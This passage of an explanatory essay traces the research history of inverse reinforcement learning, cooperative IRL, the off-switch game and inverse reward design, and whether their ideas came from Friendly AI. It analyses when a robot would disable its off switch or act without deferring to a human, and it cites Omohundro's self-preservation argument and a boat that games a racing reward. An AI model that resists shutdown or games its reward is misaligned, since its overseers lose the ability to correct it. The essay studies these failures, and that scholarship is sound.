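If she chooses tea again, the probability rises to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or about 0.88. If she chooses coffee instead, it falls back to 0.5. A larger gap between the drinks would make each choice more informative, because Ann would be less likely to choose the drink she likes less. With a gap of 3, a single choice of tea would raise the probability to 0.95.

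Yudkowsky's AI used the same rule to learn from its programmers, but he simply assumed how often they would be wrong. In Bayesian IRL, the error rate comes from a model of choice in which mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. This lets a machine learn from ordinary behaviour as well as from statements about what is good.

Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two kinds of imperfect expert, one that had not finished learning its task and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. With both, the Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards and produced better policies. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their own. When the expert is perfect, its policy is fully known and the prior favours rewards near zero,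 Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function.

Another of their theorems shows why a distribution over rewards does not by itself make a machine cautious. For any fixed posterior, the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best one for the average reward function. After Ann's first cup of tea, the robot should act as if tea were certainly worth 0.73 and coffee 0.27, so it serves tea. Because the robot in this model finishes learning before it acts, it has no reason to ask Ann or to wait for her objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to get around this result, which was already in the IRL literature. In the off-switch paper nine years later, they made nearly the same observation about agents that can learn nothing more about their reward.

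Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity differently. They noted that many policies can produce the same feature totals, so Abbeel and Ng's matching rule does not determine how the expert will behave. Their solution was to choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the expert's totals and otherwise favours no path over another. When the results of actions are certain, this gives

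P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

Paths with equal rewards are then equally likely. In one of their examples, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, gives the separate route a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route 1/3.

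Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. They used it to predict the routes of 7,403 trips kept out of the training data. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The gains were modest, but the results show that by 2008 researchers could infer preferences from the behaviour of real people on a large scale.

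### Helping a user whose goal is hidden

In the IRL work described so far, a machine watches an expert and learns to do the same task or predict what the expert will do. A group at Oregon State University studied a machine that works alongside a person while still learning what the person wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, first appeared in 2006, then as a conference paper in 2007 and a longer journal article in 2014. The group had in mind software that organizes office work and devices that help people with dementia.

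*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) models assistance as a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which one part of the state, the user's goal, is hidden from the assistant. At the start, the user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The user and the assistant then take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, and it can choose to do nothing on its turn. The two share one objective, and all rewards are counted from the user's point of view.

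After each of the user's actions, the assistant updates its belief about the goal:

P(goal | history, new action) ∝ P(goal | history) × P(new action | state, goal)

Fern and colleagues estimated the last term for a new user by assuming that people act nearly optimally, which they modeled with the same exponential formula that Ramachandran and Amir used. The assistant then scores each of its actions under every possible goal and weights each score by that goal's probability.

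Suppose an assistant can open a door on the left for a user who wants to go either left or right. Opening it saves the user two steps if the goal is on the left and adds three if it is on the right. If both goals are equally likely, the expected saving from opening the door is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 steps, so the assistant does nothing. If the user then steps left and the probability of that goal rises to 0.73, the expected saving becomes 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 3 = 0.65 steps, and the assistant opens the door.

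Fern and colleagues point out that this way of scoring actions will often lead the assistant to do nothing while the goal is very unclear. They tested the assistant on 12 people in two computer games, one in which it opened doors and one set in a kitchen, and it substantially reduced the users' effort. They assigned the goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds partway through, which the model couldn't handle because it assumes that a goal stays fixed until the task ends. They also left out actions that only gather information, such as asking a question, because users' actions usually revealed the goal quickly.

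In the journal version, Fern and colleagues proved that solving the general model exactly is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result. Nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem. The proof uses cases where the user's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Simple rules do much better when users are competent and make use of good help. An assistant that looks only one step ahead then loses, on average, no more than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start. With eight equally likely goals, this limit is three units of reward.

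The hidden-goal model comes very close to an assistance game. The person knows the objective and the machine does not, they share a reward, and the machine keeps learning while it acts. The main difference is that Fern and colleagues take the user's behaviour as given. The user acts on the current state and the goal, without considering what the assistant will learn. By contrast, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines solving an assistance game as finding a strategy for the human and the robot as a team, so the human may act partly to teach the robot.

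### Older roots in control theory and economics

Control engineers had studied a version of IRL decades before Russell named it. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of recovering the objective behind a control rule for a simple class of systems, in which the objective penalizes the square of the error and the square of the effort spent correcting it at each step. Ramachandran and Amir credit Stephen Boyd and colleagues with solving this problem in 1994.

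A heater makes a simple example. Suppose that any temperature error persists until the heater corrects it, and that each minute costs *q* × error² + *r* × correction². The heater removes a fraction *k* of the remaining error every minute. If it is minimizing its total cost over an unlimited time, then

*q*/*r* = *k*² / (1 − *k*)

If a heater removes half the error each minute, its objective must therefore weight errors half as heavily as corrections. The observer can infer this ratio but not the separate values, because *q* = 1 and *r* = 2 produce the same behaviour as *q* = 5 and *r* = 10. Ng and Russell encountered the same ambiguity of scale.

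Economists have also long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates IRL to this idea and adds that research on preference elicitation, or finding out what somebody wants, typically deals with single decisions. IRL extends the inference to long sequences of actions, in which a person may accept a bad step now to get a better one later.

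The idea of an uncertain utility function also appeared in economics. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot wrote about "adaptive utility", in which people do not fully know their own preferences and learn them from experience. In their work a consumer learns about his or her own utility, whereas an adviser or an assistant has to learn about somebody else's. An adviser who is similarly uncertain about a client's preferences can choose questions according to how much the answers would improve the final decision.

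In economics, the principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting another person to act on one's behalf. An employer, the principal, hires an employee, the agent, who has different interests and whose work the employer cannot fully observe. The employer tries to write a contract that makes good work worthwhile, but no contract covers everything. For example, a salesperson paid only by the number of sales may mislead customers. Similarly, a written reward function can leave out things its designer cares about. The comparison fits Fern and colleagues' assistant less well, because the assistant has no interests of its own and lacks only information about what the user wants.

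None of this work was about machines that people might be unable to stop. Norbert Wiener raised that problem in *Science* in 1960, in the essay whose warning Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later quoted. He worried about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot step in before the damage is done. Researchers could therefore have found a reason to worry about misstated objectives long before Friendly AI. But in that warning Wiener advised people to get the purpose right beforehand, and did not propose a machine that is uncertain about its purpose and accepts correction for that reason.

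### Safety in this work before 2014

By 2014, researchers with no evident connection to Friendly AI had developed methods for inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour, representing uncertainty about those rewards, and helping a person whose goal was hidden. Russell and Abbeel had each helped to develop IRL. The Berkeley group could therefore have taken all of these methods, not only basic IRL, from work outside Friendly AI.

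These researchers had not connected uncertainty about rewards with control over powerful machines. Neither Abbeel and Ng's paper nor Ramachandran and Amir's cites any work on the risks of advanced AI. Fern and colleagues assumed, in their simplified model of helpful actions, that the assistant could never make the user worse off. That assumption suits a program that suggests folders, but it rules out the situation that worried Wiener and Yudkowsky.

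Fern and colleagues' assistant holds back when it is unsure because the wrong help wastes the user's effort. Yudkowsky's AI listens to its programmers for a related reason, but he also argued that this would keep a machine from resisting changes to its goals even when it could. The IRL and assistance papers described here contain no such argument, so it is the idea the Berkeley group most likely took from Friendly AI, if they took anything.

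## What do assistance games, the off-switch game and inverse reward design say?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016 because they thought ordinary IRL would give a helpful robot the wrong goal and too little information. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, and a robot that adopted their reward function would want coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot's one permanent goal is instead to maximize the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is.

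The lack of information is harder to fix. IRL assumes that people do a task as efficiently as they can, as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain these things, and the robot might ask what a button does or try making a cup itself. Ordinary IRL doesn't model this teaching and learning, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled them as a game that the human and the robot play together.

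### The CIRL game

A CIRL game consists of:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions available to the human and to the robot
- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- Θ, the possible values of θ, which describes what the human wants
- *R*, the reward for each combination of state, human action, robot action and θ
- *P*₀, the probability of each starting state and value of θ
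- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from *P*₀. Only the human observes θ, but both players know *P*₀. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both earn the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The robot can't see this reward, which would give it direct evidence about θ, so it has to learn about θ from what the human does. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and the designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal.

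Planning for two players who know different things is NEXP-complete in general, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the players' knowledge differs only in θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot which action to take and gives the human a rule for choosing an action based on θ.

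This turns the game into a problem for a single agent, the coordinator. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. The number of states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ, so 100 world states and 10 values of θ give 1,000 states. An optimal robot can then ignore most of the game's history, because it needs only the current world state and its current belief about θ.

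The coordinator still has many more options than either player. If the human has three possible actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules at each step. The method also assumes that the human and the robot agreed on a joint strategy before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program real people to follow such a strategy, but suggest that the result might help train people to be better teachers.

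### Why expert demonstrations teach badly

In the earlier paperclips-and-staples example, the human makes two items and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human's rule for choosing was given in that example, but CIRL also determines which rule the human should use.

Russell (2019) retells the example in *Human Compatible* with a human, Harriet, and a robot, Robbie. Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. A robot using IRL assumes she behaves this way, so it infers from two staples that a paperclip is worth less than 50 cents to her, and it makes 90 staples. These are worth $49.50 to her, which brings the total to $50.60. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 10 cents, but Robbie infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then $51.00, so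 Harriet does better by giving a demonstration that is worth slightly less in itself.

To find the best pair of strategies, Russell first assumes that Harriet chooses as if she were alone and works out Robbie's best reply. He then works out Harriet's best reply to Robbie's strategy, and continues until neither strategy changes. Harriet ends up making two staples if a paperclip is worth less than 44.6 cents, two paperclips if it is worth more than 55.4 cents, and one of each in between. At 44.6 cents, the 92 staples she and Robbie could make together are worth the same as 51 of each item.

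Robbie never learns Harriet's exact values, but it acts almost exactly as it would if it knew them. Russell writes that its behavior would be the same, but a Robbie that knew the values would switch from 90 staples to the mixed batch at 44.4 cents instead of 44.6. Between those two figures, Robbie makes the wrong batch, which costs Harriet at most 11 cents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects them. People therefore have a reason to violate IRL's central assumption that they will demonstrate expert behavior. The group predicted that experienced users would do so and warned that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

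They also tested teaching in a larger problem, in which a robot moved around a grid. During the first half of each run, a simulated human steered from the middle of the grid while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random place and collected reward by itself. The reward at each place depended on how close that place was to certain points. Both players knew where the points were, but only the human knew how good or bad each one was.

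The expert human simply maximized reward during the demonstration. The teaching human chose a path by a different rule:

path = the one that maximizes [ reward of the path − η × (mismatch)² ]

The mismatch is the difference between the path's feature totals and the totals the robot would expect from someone with the human's true preferences. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to be informative. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher visited both good areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards was much more accurate.

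The main experiment used maps with 3 and 10 features and 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost because it did not know θ. Two other measures compared the robot's inferences with the truth. Teaching beat expert demonstration on all three, with F statistics above 962 and *p* below 0.0001. An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for these results. The statistics do not measure how much reward teaching gained. No people took part, so the experiment shows that well-chosen demonstrations help a robot but not that people would give them.

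A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be and found that regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot tell apart preferences that lead to the same perfect path.

### The off-switch game

CIRL is a model of how a robot should learn from a person who is helping it. The 2016 paper doesn't discuss what the robot should do when the person wants to stop it, which is the subject of the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based this second model on CIRL to examine the informal argument that a robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, will resist being switched off because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

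The robot is considering some action and does not know its value to the human, *U*. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait, in which case the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead. The payoffs, which both players share, are:

| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
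|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the robot go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore keeps all the good outcomes and replaces all the bad ones with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the robot's incentive to wait, meaning how much better waiting is than the best alternative. Their first theorem states that with a rational human

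Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) } ≥ 0

E stands for an average and P for a probability. The first quantity in the brackets is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

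Russell gives an example in which Robbie is Harriet's personal assistant and could book her into an expensive hotel. Robbie believes that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Its options are worth:

- booking at once: the average of the range, which is 10
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: a 40% chance that Harriet stops it, worth 0, and a 60% chance that she approves, worth 30 on average, for a total of 18

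Robbie waits, and its incentive to do so is 18 − 10 = 8. The theorem gives the same answer, because the smaller of 30 × 0.6 and 20 × 0.4 is 8. If the range were −60 to +40, a robot that couldn't consult Harriet would switch itself off. Waiting would give it a 40% chance of an average gain of 20, so its incentive to wait would again be 8.

Robbie accepts the off switch because Harriet's decision depends on how good the booking is for her. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 5, compared with 10 for booking at once, so Robbie would do better to book. The same is true of an off switch that lightning might trigger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the standard decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here, the human's choice gives the robot information about whether *U* is positive or negative.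 This formalizes the argument, missing from the earlier IRL and assistance papers, that uncertainty about the goal gives a machine a reason to accept correction.

Robbie's incentive to ask is also limited, because Harriet's time is valuable. If the interruption reduced the value to her by more than 8, Robbie would book the hotel without asking. Russell thinks this is right, and adds that someone who is very grumpy about interruptions shouldn't be surprised if a robot sometimes does things she doesn't like.

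### Humans who make mistakes

Russell compares the perfectly rational human in these theorems to the perfectly rigid beam in a structural engineer's calculations. Neither exists, so an engineer has to know how well a result holds when the assumption is only roughly true. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with some fixed probability, whatever the stakes. Waiting is worth 18 if she is right and −8 if she is wrong, because she then blocks every good booking and allows every bad one. With a 10% error rate, waiting is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4, which is still better than booking at once. If she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, Robbie should book without waiting for her.

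Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model the human as noisily rational, as in Bayesian IRL. The probability that the human lets the robot go ahead is

P(go ahead) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

The number β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 10, Harriet would approve a booking worth −20 about 12% of the time and a booking worth −1 about 48% of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

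Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override)

The slope is how quickly the chance of approval rises with *U*, so it roughly measures how rational the human is. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's own best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and the second is the loss overrides would cause if they were random. The robot waits when it is very uncertain and the human is fairly reliable.

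When the robot is certain about *U*, the variance is zero and the benefit disappears. Waiting is then best only if the human never makes a mistake. If Robbie were sure the hotel was worth 10, it would expect this error-prone Harriet to approve the booking 73% of the time. Waiting would be worth 7.3, so Robbie would book the hotel itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this behaviour with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They argue that the car knows it should drive there safely, and that giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But a car that was wrongly certain of its goal would treat an adult the same way. Critics later emphasized this limit on deference.

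Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. "The Off-Switch Game" considers a company that builds robots for customers with varying tastes. Each robot gets a noisy reading of its customer's preferences. If the company programmed the robot to treat this reading as less reliable than it is, the robot would be more likely to wait, but beyond a certain point it would also be less useful. In the paper's simulations, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched what Bayes's rule implied.

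The loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that can propose any of ten hotels must choose which one to show Harriet. If it distrusts everything it knows about her tastes, it will often choose badly, and she can use the off switch only to reject its proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also noted that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

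### Inverse reward design

In CIRL, the human knows the reward and shows it through actions. In practice, engineers usually write a reward function, and they often leave something out. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Alice is building a robot, Rob, to travel to a target. She expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function favours short routes and penalizes grass. Rob then encounters lava, for which the function has no sensible value. A robot that follows the function literally may drive straight in.

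To treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants, inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the environment they have in mind. Each reward function is a list of weights on features, such as the number of dirt squares that Rob crosses. Let *w*\* be the weights that Alice truly wants and *w̃* the weights she wrote. Let φ̃ be the feature totals that Rob would be expected to collect in the training environment by following *w̃*. The probability that she writes *w̃* is then

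P(*w̃* | *w*\*, training environment) ∝ exp(β × *w*\* · φ̃)

In this formula a larger β means a better designer. Bayes's rule turns the formula around to give Rob's belief about the true weights:

P(*w*\* | *w̃*, training environment) ∝ P(*w*\*) × exp(β × *w*\* · φ̃) / *Z*(*w*\*)

*Z*(*w*\*) adds up the exponential term for every function Alice could have written. Without it, Rob would favour weights that give every possible route a high reward, even though those weights don't explain why Alice chose this function over another.

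Suppose Rob's route in training crosses eight squares of dirt, reaches one target and touches no grass or lava. Then *w*\* · φ̃ is eight times the dirt weight plus the target weight. The lava weight is multiplied by zero and drops out. It also drops out of *Z*, because no function could have led Rob into lava in an environment that had none. Rob therefore gets no direct information about lava from Alice's function, whatever weight it gives lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

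Computing *Z* exactly is impractical, because Rob would have to solve a planning problem for every function that Alice might have written. The group tried two approximations, one using a random sample of functions and the other using IRL directly. In the second, Rob works out how it would behave in training if it followed Alice's function, pretends that it has watched β demonstrations of that behaviour, and infers the reward from them. The more Rob trusts Alice as a designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

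### Making Rob cautious

Rob's uncertainty about lava does not by itself keep Rob out of it. Suppose a short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a safe route takes eight steps. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and Rob thinks the lava is equally likely to add 5 or subtract 5. The lava adds 0 on average, so the expected reward is −4 for the short route and −8 for the safe one. A robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short route.

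Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had Rob plan for the worst case. Rob samples weights that fit its beliefs and scores each step using whichever of them rates that step lowest. In the example, the short route now scores −9 and the safe route −8, so Rob goes around. The off-switch robot did not need this rule because it could wait for the human's answer. Rob has nobody to ask in these tests, so its caution comes from both its uncertainty and the planning rule the researchers added.

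Adding a constant to every feature makes no difference to a robot that maximizes expected reward, but it can change which option looks worst to a robot that plans for the worst case. Worst-case planning therefore needs a reference point to compare rewards with. In preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average set of features that the robot would have collected in training.

The group tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often a robot entered lava when it used IRD and when it followed the written reward function literally.

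"Inverse Reward Design" begins with two simple versions of its lava experiment. In one, Rob could recognize lava, but Alice had never considered it. In the other, Rob had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Alice's reward function might rely on either sensor, since both worked equally well in training. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized.

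In two harder versions, Rob had no label for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers whose average and spread depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a reward function directly to 1,000 sample observations. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognize the three kinds of terrain and attached the rewards to its labels.

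The IRD robots avoided lava much better than the literal robot. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which labelled each square before Rob evaluated it and so had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target.

These tests were small, and the researchers chose the reward functions themselves instead of asking people to design them. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that Rob can represent. Worst-case planning also makes Rob avoid anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected it would be better for the robot to ask its designer follow-up questions.

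### Russell's three principles

Russell summarizes this approach in *Human Compatible* with three principles, which he intends as a guide for researchers and not as laws for machines to obey. Each corresponds to a feature of the formal models:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." In CIRL, this is the shared reward. The robot's payoff is whatever the human's θ makes it, and the robot puts no separate value on its own survival.
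2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." In CIRL, only the human observes θ. The off-switch game shows how this uncertainty can lead a robot to accept being switched off.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." In CIRL, the robot learns θ from the human's actions. IRD extends this to the act of writing a reward function.

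In a newsletter about the book, Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, matched the principles to CIRL in much the same way. He listed IRD under the third principle, among papers that address part of the problem of connecting behaviour to preferences.

The models came before *Human Compatible*. Russell (2017) presented an earlier version of the book's principles in conference slides that January, after the papers on CIRL and the off-switch game but before the one on IRD. The slides use the word "values" where the book uses "preferences". Russell explains in the book that people take "values" to be about morality and then ask whose morals he plans to install. He means only what people would choose if they could see their possible futures in enough detail. Since the principles summarize work the group had already begun, the place to look for the idea's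 origin is the period before CIRL, not the writing of the book.

The third principle does not require a machine to imitate what it sees. Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. The machine should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for ways to help that don't harm others. It should also interpret instructions in context. In another example, Harriet has stopped at a petrol station in the desert and sends Robbie for coffee. The station has none, and the nearest town is 200 miles away. Her request suggests that she wants coffee and believes there is some nearby at a reasonable price. Robbie should report back instead of setting off on a ten-day trip. IRD makes the same kind of inference about the situation a designer had in mind.

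### Assistance games after *Human Compatible*

Russell's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists later extensions of the basic game to several humans and to humans who do not know their own preferences. It also states that, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. Unsolved problems include how a machine should weigh different people's interests and how to stop it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

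Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes CIRL as the base case of assistance games and examines what happens when teaching goes wrong. In one model, the human has to learn by experience which of several options is best, and can use each choice to signal to the robot. Such signals can achieve the best possible learning performance, but performance can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets them by a different code from the one the human is using. This seriously limits the strategies that CIRL calculates, since a real person and a real robot may never have agreed on a code.

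The dissertation also considers a robot whose model of human preferences leaves out something people care about. Such a robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with some positive probability, however long it learns. In CIRL, the set Θ therefore matters as much as the learning rule, because the robot can't learn a preference that Θ doesn't include.

By 2025, researchers were trying to solve much larger assistance games. A survey page, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists *AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues including Russell and Dragan. Judging by its title, the paper addresses the computational difficulty that remained after the 2016 reduction to a single-agent problem. The page also lists a paper by Scott Emmons, Russell and others on assistants that interfere with what a person can observe.

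Some of this work now involves language models. The same page lists *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by an overlapping group that also includes Dragan. Empowering people means increasing what they are able to do, and an assistant can try to do this without first working out what they want. Russell had noted in his chapter that a robot that knows nothing about human preferences can still help by giving people more options. An assistant trained only to empower people would not need a probability distribution over rewards, which is the part of CIRL that most resembles Friendly AI. Other researchers have kept the original structure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a single-round game like the off-switch game.

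## What do the reference lists show, and what can they not show?

In the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite 26 works, mostly from machine learning, robotics and economics. Nine are about inferring rewards or payoffs from behaviour, and six are about teaching and communication. The only one about superintelligence is Bostrom's book, cited once in the introduction for the point that matching a machine's values to people's has long-term implications for humanity. Nothing on the list is by Yudkowsky or MIRI.

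The group credits particular ideas quite precisely. They describe Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model as a special case of CIRL, which makes it the most closely related work they name. They relate the human's incentive to teach to research on choosing good examples for a learner and on movements that make a robot's intentions easy to read. Dragan had co-written a paper on such movements in 2013, so the group already had experience with the main thing CIRL adds to Fern and colleagues' assistant, a person who acts to inform the machine.

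The passage closest to Friendly AI comes at the end of the paper, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues return to Wiener's warning. They write that it is best not to put a specific purpose into a machine, and instead to design machines that provably converge on the right purpose. They cite only Wiener here and present the answer as their own belief. If they had taken it from Yudkowsky or Dewey, this would have been an obvious place to mention them.

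### What the group credited to MIRI

Seven of the off-switch paper's 13 references concern the dangers of AI or switching machines off. They include a 1951 radio lecture by Alan Turing and a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that self-preservation is a useful step towards almost any goal. Another is a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky on corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown. In the papers on CIRL, the off-switch game and inverse reward design, this is the only citation of anything Yudkowsky helped to write.

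Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that Soares and his co-authors took an initial step towards formalizing Omohundro's argument. The "key difference" in their own model, they write, is that the robot accounts for possible error in its estimate of utility. In the abstract, they call the need for this uncertainty "our key insight". So they credit MIRI's researchers with work on the problem but present the robot's uncertainty as their own contribution.

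Yudkowsky had published an informal version of that solution in 2001. If the group had known this and seen the likeness, they would probably have mentioned it when they compared their model with a paper he co-wrote. So their claim to the insight is some evidence that they either did not know the 2001 text or did not see it as the same idea. The claim is also consistent with their having borrowed the problem but not the method.

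The inverse reward design paper has 24 references, none of them by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or MIRI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took its formal structure from work on reward design by Satinder Singh and colleagues. In a reward design problem, a designer has a true measure of success and chooses a reward function that will make an agent do well by that measure. Singh and colleagues noticed that the best reward function for an agent with limited abilities may differ from the true measure. For example, an agent that cannot plan far ahead might need rewards for intermediate steps. Inverse reward design reverses this problem and assumes that the designer, rather than the agent, has limited abilities.

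The group borrowed from linguistics the idea of reading a reward function in context. In the models they cite, a listener infers a speaker's meaning from how the speaker expected a literal-minded listener to respond. In inverse reward design, the designer is the speaker and Rob is the listener. Apart from the group's own earlier papers, the only references on AI safety are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and a blog post about a boat in a racing game that looped in place collecting points instead of finishing the race. Those two references supply terms and examples for what goes wrong, but not the method of inference.

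Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation is a better test because it has 181 references and a whole chapter on related work. In that chapter, he writes that the technical starting point for his analysis was IRL. About a dozen of the references are to other people's work on AI safety. Yudkowsky appears only as a co-author of the corrigibility paper, and Dewey does not appear at all. Hadfield-Menell again says that the key difference between his work and the corrigibility paper is that his robot knows it does not know the utility function.

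The dissertation also points to an older source for the idea of machines that look past people's literal instructions. In 1969, Warren Teitelman described a programming system that corrected programmers' mistakes by interpreting their intentions, a kind of system now known as "Do What I Mean". Yudkowsky's AI resembles this too, because it learns from typing errors that words can differ from intentions. Friendly AI and inverse reward design could both have drawn on this tradition in computing without either borrowing from the other.

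### Routes through a textbook and a popular book

All three Berkeley papers cite the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, two of them for its robot vacuum example. The same edition briefly discusses Friendly AI and summarizes a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, which Dewey cited in 2011. Russell and Norvig report Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the robot will learn and change. They conclude that the challenge is to give AI systems utility functions that stay friendly through such changes.

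The textbook passage is the clearest sign that Russell knew of Friendly AI before CIRL. Norvig may have written it, but it appeared under both their names six years before the CIRL paper. The passage describes fallible designers and a machine whose goals must survive change, but not a machine that treats its own goal as a guess, so a reader could learn about Yudkowsky's problem from the textbook without learning his solution.

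Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains much more of the solution. In a chapter on how a machine might acquire values, he imagines giving an AI the goal of realizing whatever values are described in a sealed envelope. The AI does not know what the envelope contains, but can form hypotheses and test them against evidence. Bostrom then sets out a formal version of value learning based on Dewey's paper.

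The same chapter describes external reference semantics by name and credits Yudkowsky. It also covers causal validity semantics, and the next chapter discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length. Someone who had never read *Creating Friendly AI* could therefore have learned its main proposals from a widely read book published two years before CIRL.

The Berkeley group knew of Bostrom's book, since they cited it in the CIRL paper. This makes borrowing through an intermediary quite plausible for CIRL. It is also plausible for inverse reward design, which, like causal validity semantics, treats a designer's instructions as imperfect evidence of what the designer meant. But the group cited Bostrom for the importance of the problem, not for the design. If they had knowingly taken the design from him, they would probably have cited him for it. The citation also does not show which chapters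 they had read.

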